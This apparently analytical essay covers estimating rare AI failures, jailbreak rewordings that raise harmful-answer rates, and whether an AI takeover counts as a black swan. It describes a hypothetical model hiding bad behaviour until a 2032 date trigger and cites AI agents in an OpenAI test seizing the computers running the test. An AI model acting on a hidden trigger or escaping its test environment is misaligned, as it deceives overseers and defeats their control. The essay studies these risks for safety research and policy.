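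"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, including strings of English words and strings of Spanish words. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method for estimating these probabilities could use only 65,536 runs.

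Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the target token more likely. Another method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records the model's internal activity just before the final step, and doesn't need to find such an input. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking them individually.

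An engineer with 1,000 days of wind and tide records could do the same by pairing each day's wind with every day's tide, producing a million imaginary days. The result is reliable only if wind and tide are independent, and assuming they are can badly mislead someone estimating the risk of extreme wind and tide occurring together.

Wu and Hilton found the two search methods most accurate, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and all three beat naive sampling. But the search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

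Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this adjustment with a measure of error that can handle zeros. They also tried a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, just as six 1-in-10 chances in a row make a 1-in-a-million chance. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to give estimates that were too high. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

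Which method is better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's original measure also penalizes underestimates more, giving a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 to one ten times too high. That imbalance may suit someone guarding against a catastrophe, but it may not suit someone who has to investigate every alarm.

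Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the probability of rare events without running any samples. They calculated how the statistical properties of random inputs change as they pass through each layer of a simple neural network. With as much computing as 5,695 samples would need, their relative error was below 30 per cent for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. The networks were untrained, with random parameters. Training gives a network structure that the calculation does not take into account, so the method does not yet work for useful models.

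None of this research can certify that a real AI system is safe. Parulekar and Liu say this about their method, and note that the language models they tested had at most four layers. A practical method would also have to handle realistic requests and failures that unfold over many steps, because a developer worried about a single token could block it.

### When the requests change

All these estimates assume that requests to the deployed model will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. It can fail when users find new purposes for a model or when attackers design *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get around its safety training.

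Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries, but 28 per cent of the time for the most dangerous rewording.

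If a billion people sent the original request, about 130 would get a harmful answer. If one in 1,000 of the billion switched to the more dangerous wording, about 280,000 more people would get one, even though the model and the meaning of the request were the same. This example uses the worst of 25 rewordings, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical change. The change was also made deliberately in a laboratory, and a developer would need records of real requests over time to learn how often such shifts happen.

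The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when conditions change. The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that looks for clues about the date, behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Changing the dates in some newspaper articles might not trigger the bad behaviour, because the model could notice other details that don't fit.

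Hilton suggests randomising many details at once, including the names of politicians, so that at least a few of the resulting articles might convince the model. Researchers could then estimate the probability of the bad behaviour across the collection, even if they never found an article that triggered it. This would turn a problem of changing conditions into one of estimating a rare event under fixed conditions. The method works only if the collection includes something close enough to the real trigger. A listener asked why the risk under ordinary inputs should represent the risk under hostile ones. Hilton compared the method to other kinds of training against attacks, but was not sure that this was a good answer.

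### Do language models neglect rare events?

A model could estimate every probability correctly and still produce one dangerous answer in a million, so its failure rate does not show how it weighs probabilities.

Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect neural networks to neglect rare dangers. Ordinary training uses a sample of examples, which may not include a dangerous event, so the finished network may take no account of it. People who press a button seven times and never see the rare loss are in a similar position. But language models also learn from written accounts of rare disasters, and people who read about a small risk tend to give it extra weight. These influences could oppose each other, and the experiments on failure rates do not show which is stronger. Researchers could test this by giving models the psychologists' tests with both described and experienced risks.

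### Should AI systems be antifragile?

Jin and Lee argue that AI safety should be *antifragile*, Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks. A shock makes an antifragile system better at handling the next one, even a larger one, whereas a robust system keeps working during a disturbance and a resilient one recovers afterwards. They want developers to expose AI systems to rare events under controlled conditions, watch for new kinds of attack, and continue stress-testing after release. If this worked, the robustness gap (the loss from acting on a mistaken model of the world) would shrink over time.

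Jin and Lee argue that model updates respond to known problems, while new weaknesses can appear faster than developers can fix them. This is their reply to critics who say that developers already test and update their models often. They also argue against accepting a fixed level of risk in return for simpler certification, as others would, because a once-in-a-decade disaster is almost guaranteed over a long enough period.

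A more serious objection is that experimenting on a system by deliberately stressing it conflicts with the caution that safety requires. Jin and Lee would keep the existing safeguards and run the stress tests in simulations or small trials, where a failure does no lasting damage. This answers the objection for most software, but a trial becomes harder to keep harmless as it more closely resembles a real catastrophe.

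Jin and Lee find partial support in existing practice. In some projects, people repeatedly write examples that fool a model, and researchers use those examples to improve it. Companies similarly hire testers to attack their systems. They also cite 2023 research that found exposure to a wider range of situations helped a system adapt safely to new ones. Jin and Lee acknowledge that such examples mostly show fast adaptation or repeated repair, which is less than they are asking for.

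The proposal depends on whether practice with small failures protects against larger and different ones. Wu and Hilton report that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them, generally gives weak protection against failures found by a different search method. If the worst failures have a different cause from the small ones, as Sornette's dragon-kings do, practice may help even less. A fair test would train one copy of a model on mild stresses, leave another copy unchanged, and compare them on a kind of attack new to both.

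### Which of these failures are black swans?

None of these experiments produced a failure severe enough to be a black swan in Taleb's sense. A miscounted mug and an unwanted "tree" are harmless, and the harmful answers occurred only in the laboratory. But the same kinds of failure could be disastrous in a system that controls something important, and they would surprise different people.

If more tests with the same mix of requests would have revealed a failure, it was an ordinary rare event that the developer had undersampled. A developer who calculates what failure rate is still possible after 10,000 tests without a failure should expect some failures later, but one could still be a black swan to a hospital that took those tests as proof of safety. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the hospital's mistake is an estimation gap, which their formal definition leaves out.

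The automated judge is a better example of their perception gap. If a judge cannot detect a kind of harm, it will mark those answers as safe no matter how many the developer collects, like the gambler who mistakes black balls for white in poor light. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that escapes detection. Importance sampling would not correct this, because it counts only the answers that the judge flags.

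Tests drawn from today's requests might never reveal the problem with the model that waits for 2032. Because Hilton has described the possibility, such a disaster would be a grey swan for anyone who takes it seriously, but a black swan for an operator who had ruled it out.

The estimation methods cannot give a probability for failures that nobody has imagined, because each method requires someone to specify first which behaviour to look for. Haugen and Vinnem would call only these unimagined failures black swans.

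## Forecasts and expert judgement about AI catastrophe

Some writers call advanced AI itself a black swan. They argue that its most extreme effects could outweigh all its others combined, and that nobody can forecast its arrival from past cases because there are none. On this view, people should prepare for outcomes that now sound like science fiction.

People who reject the black swan label for an AI catastrophe usually argue that experts have publicly predicted one for years, which would make it a grey swan at most. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a more specific warning in November 2026. He said in the lectures that make up Christiano and Wiblin's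 *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and control what happens on Earth. A US president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

### Is a takeover a black swan?

Whether an AI takeover would be a black swan on Taleb's definition depends on the observer. It would not be one for Christiano. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) suggests that it could be one for LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta.

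Taleb also requires that nothing in the past points convincingly to the event, and experts disagree about whether past events point to an AI catastrophe. Christiano cites an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their test. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. Taleb's third attribute is that people invent an explanation afterwards, so a takeover that killed everyone could not meet it.

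In Aven's scheme, an AI takeover is a dismissed event for anyone who has considered it and judged it negligible, and an unknown known for an official who has never come across the argument. Haugen and Vinnem would not call it a black swan, because people have conceived of it, and neither would Paté-Cornell. As with Covid-19, their answer could change if the event were described more narrowly, since a takeover might happen by a route nobody had thought of.

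Barth and Schreft's definition is harder to apply to an AI takeover. Their grey swans lie within human experience, and no AI has ever taken over. Their black swans include events for which the prevailing models are missing or badly wrong. Christiano says that nobody has a quantitative model of a takeover or a set of similar past events from which to estimate its frequency. An economist could therefore call a takeover a black swan even though people have discussed the possibility for decades.

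Lee and colleagues' definition fits an AI takeover poorly. It assumes an unchanging environment, whereas a takeover would probably require AI systems more capable than today's. It also requires people to underestimate the harm, but someone who thinks a takeover is impossible may still recognize how harmful one would be.

"Grey swan" best describes an AI takeover, in the sense of an event that is known to be possible but whose probability is poorly known. We can't infer from the label whether a takeover will happen, since people can predict something for decades and be wrong.

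### What the experts' numbers mean

In September 2026, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A constant risk of 4 per cent a year would give about 11.5 per cent over three years, so his figures imply that the risk averages about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years. In November he said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hopes the chance is much lower in practice, because he does not expect development to go that fast.

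Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His estimate is not directly comparable with Christiano's, because people might survive a takeover and because Hinton's, as reported there, has no deadline.

Christiano says any estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is a subjective opinion. Nobody can check these estimates against thousands of cases, as an insurer can with house fires. The next best check is how well the same kinds of people have predicted other developments in AI.

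### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

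| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI would solve a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd | AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
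| *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress | The largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI company leaders | Various developments within six months | Typically six to 18 months |

The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He did better at forecasting the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a person. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track in October. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

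These misses are less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so a single wrong guess made several of his forecasts too low. Forecasters who had all assumed a slowdown would also have been wrong together. The record is good evidence that people underestimated this period of progress, but it contains much less information than the same number of independent misses would.

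### From pace to catastrophe

A record of underestimating AI progress is only weak evidence that someone is also underestimating the danger, because how capable AI becomes and how much harm it does are separate questions.

In Walker's interview *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb argues that a good forecast of a disease's growth rate does not provide a good forecast of deaths, because deaths depend exponentially on the rate. At a continuous growth rate of 10 per cent a day, cases grow about 22,000-fold in 100 days; at 12 per cent, they grow about 163,000-fold. If the harm from AI also compounds, even forecasters with an excellent record of predicting its pace could be badly wrong about the damage.

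In Todd's results, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, even though they greatly underestimated AI's capabilities, including its maths scores. Inferring the effect on jobs from those scores would have produced a worse forecast.

An error about the pace of AI development matters to anyone who was confident because they expected to have plenty of time. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an AI takeover once AI can automate its own development. If the official learns that this automation will come in 2028 rather than 2045, the danger arrives 17 years sooner. The chance of a takeover remains 2 per cent unless the lost years would have made AI safer, as many people who worry about the pace believe.

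Better forecasters may help with such conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question, including what would follow if a particular party won. What would follow if AI automated its own research is also a conditional question, and there are no past cases against which to score forecasts about it.

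### The case against taking a takeover seriously

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for people to control, or whether one is possible. He thinks building one would take many key innovations beyond enlarging today's language models. AI companies reply that their models will find these innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a "rhetorical crutch" that futurists have used since the 1960s to discuss such scenarios without engaging with the technical questions.

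The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that there is no rational basis for concern because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than people. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that the same argument would justify dismissing every technology that does not exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

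Häggström also quotes a passage from *The Black Swan* in which a Stone Age planner who has to predict the wheel must already know roughly how to make one. Taleb uses this to show that inventions are difficult to predict, and Häggström agrees. Hattiangadi treats the same difficulty as a reason to ignore possible inventions. Häggström is right that not knowing how to build something does not show that nobody will build it. But Rutherford's mistake is famous because the technology arrived, and many other speculative inventions never did, so we cannot infer from this example how often such dismissals are wrong.

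Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptic's talk, describes how physicists calculated, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust the answer because they understood the relevant laws fairly well. No such calculation exists for an AI takeover, so Christiano has no firm basis for his 15 per cent, but nobody has a calculated margin of safety either.

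Incentives are another reason for doubt. Infobae cites the website Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. LeCun may have an incentive too, since he is starting an AI company. These motives are a reason to check each side's arguments, but they do not refute them.

### Does the label protect the claim from testing?

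If black swans are unpredictable by definition, a writer who calls an AI takeover a black swan can treat both missing evidence and failed forecasts as expected. Doubters fairly object that the difficulty of foreseeing an event is no reason to think it likely, and that the same argument could support belief in any disaster.

The complaint has less force against Christiano, who gives a period and a rough probability, but the outcome will barely test his estimate. For someone evenly split between his September figure of 15 per cent and a doubter's figure of 0.1 per cent, three years without a takeover should reduce confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to 46 per cent, because a takeover is unlikely under both estimates. A takeover would be strong evidence against the lower figure, but it would come too late to be useful.

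The steps in Christiano's argument are easier to test. One is that AI will soon speed up AI research, with each improvement accelerating the next. According to Infobae, he had put the chance of sustained acceleration at 50 per cent two months before his lectures and had since raised it to about two thirds, while warning that the data were poor. He also cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed about 40 per cent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier.

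That rise in scores suggests that current methods can still improve. It does not show that they lead to a machine beyond human control, which is Newport's main point. If scores stopped rising, or if AI wrote a growing share of the research without speeding it up, Christiano's timetable would look much less plausible within a year or two.

### Taleb on AI and the burden of proof

Taleb's comments on AI in two 2026 interviews are about investors. In February, he said that markets underprice the risk of a large fall and overestimate how long today's AI leaders will last (Kniazhevich, *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*, 2026). In October, he said that nobody can predict which innovations will make AI truly effective (InternetUA, *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ*, 2026). He added that pioneers of a new technology rarely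 get the profits, citing Apple, which helped create the personal computer market and later came close to bankruptcy. Investors can follow this advice by buying protection against a market crash, but they can't buy protection against an AI takeover.

Taleb and his co-authors (2014) set out a version of the precautionary principle. If an action might severely harm the public, and scientists are not nearly certain that it is safe, the people who propose it must show that it will not cause that harm. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops because they thought the harm could be global. They were less worried about nuclear energy because its harm was comparatively limited and better understood.

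Applied to AI, this rule would put the burden of proof on developers, and Hattiangadi's argument would not be enough to meet it. The rule still needs some test of which suspicions deserve a response, as Tetlock and colleagues' objection to Taleb implies.

### Kolt's case for preparedness

The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies the term to AI regulation in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023). He is concerned that automated systems could harm society as a whole, for example by manipulating what people read and hear, distorting social values or destabilising political institutions. He argues that companies have little incentive to prevent such harm because most of it falls on others. He also thinks proposals such as the European Union's AI Act and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights mainly address immediate risks.

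Kolt asks regulators to practise "algorithmic preparedness" and offers five principles for writing rules that address large risks before they cause harm. He draws on fields such as public health and financial supervision, where officials already plan for disasters that may never happen.

Kolt describes these dangers in advance, so they are not unknown unknowns, and Haugen and Vinnem would not call them black swans. This only slightly weakens his argument, because a company that doesn't pay for a diffuse harm has the same weak incentive to prevent it whether or not anyone foresaw it.

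### Writing the scenarios down

Regulators who accept Kolt's advice still have to decide which catastrophes to prepare for. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to extend the list. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Analysts who rely on the first group make the mistake Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is believing that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

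They take as their model a survey of insurers under the US government's terrorism insurance programme. The survey described a kind of attack that has never taken place, in which a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

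Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, repeatedly:

1. One group writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including who does what and which actions could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the probability of the event and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates as real incidents occur.
4. The organisers combine the results, publish them along with the story, and start again with a new one.

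Suppose AI failures have so far caused one loss of $50 million every five years, an average of $10 million a year. A writer then describes an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and underwriters estimate that it has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. This scenario adds $50 million to the expected annual loss, five times the amount based on past losses.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, and they think the method can reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency. A vaguely imagined disaster can seem likely until someone has to spell out each step and estimate the probability of the whole sequence.

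The detail helps underwriters estimate the damage, but it also makes the exact story extremely unlikely. If terrorists were equally likely to attack any of 50 cities, an estimate for Atlanta alone would leave out 98 per cent of the risk. Underwriters therefore have to say which wider class of events each story represents, and make sure that no two stories cover the same class.

The method cannot assess scenarios that nobody has written. It can only reduce their number, so the total is incomplete even if every estimate is correct. As a rough check, if new rounds keep producing very harmful scenarios unlike any of the earlier ones, many more probably remain. If new rounds stop producing them, the writers may have covered most of the dangers or may share the same blind spots. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has imagined it, although the designers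 at Fukushima ignored even recorded tsunamis.

### What each definition asks of AI policy

If the operator of a national power grid wants AI agents to take over routine control, a regulator who mainly fears conceivable failures will list them, test for each one and set thresholds. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind by Holden Karnofsky, in which developers commit in advance to shutting down a model if it shows a specified dangerous ability. The approach gives everyone a clear rule, but it covers only the listed abilities.

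If the main fear is of failures nobody has imagined, the money should go to manual controls, staff who still know how to use them, and spare equipment. These help people recover whatever the cause, but they are less useful against a takeover in Christiano's sense, which removes the power to recover. Protection against a takeover has to come earlier, for example by limiting which systems the agents can reach.

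Lee and colleagues argue that the regulator should first find out which dangers the operator treats as impossible and what losses the operator thinks they would cause. That requires evidence, including records of near misses, and Christiano complains that AI companies hold most of it. According to Infobae, he said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about the acceleration of research, but could not publish the results. Outsiders who never see such data have less evidence for judging the risks.

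On the changing-world view, any of these checks can go out of date. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later find a deadlier plan. A regulator who accepts this view will repeat the tests whenever the model or its use changes.

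### Harm without an event

All these definitions assume that a catastrophe is an event, but some of the harm people fear from AI may build up slowly. Meta's chief AI officer, quoted by Common Dreams, warns against a "handover" of society to AI. This could happen without anyone deciding on it. If 3 per cent of the officials who can still do their jobs without AI lost that ability each year, about half would have lost it after 23 years, and no single year would stand out.

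Such a gradual loss of control is not an outlier, so it lacks Taleb's first attribute of a black swan. It also fails Lee and colleagues' test of rarity, because a little of it happens every day. Kolt's distortion of social values could be just as gradual. Most of the harm would happen before the day when people try to take back control and find that they cannot. A defender of the term might call that day the black swan, and it could surprise people, but a policy of waiting for surprising events would miss the earlier harm.

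Carpenter and colleagues' equation for losses includes slow harm as a steady trend added to the sudden jumps, but the stories in their procedure describe only the jumps. Regulators could measure the trend directly, for instance by switching off the AI systems in a few hospitals or ministries for a day each year, with safeguards in place, and recording how much of the work the staff could still do.
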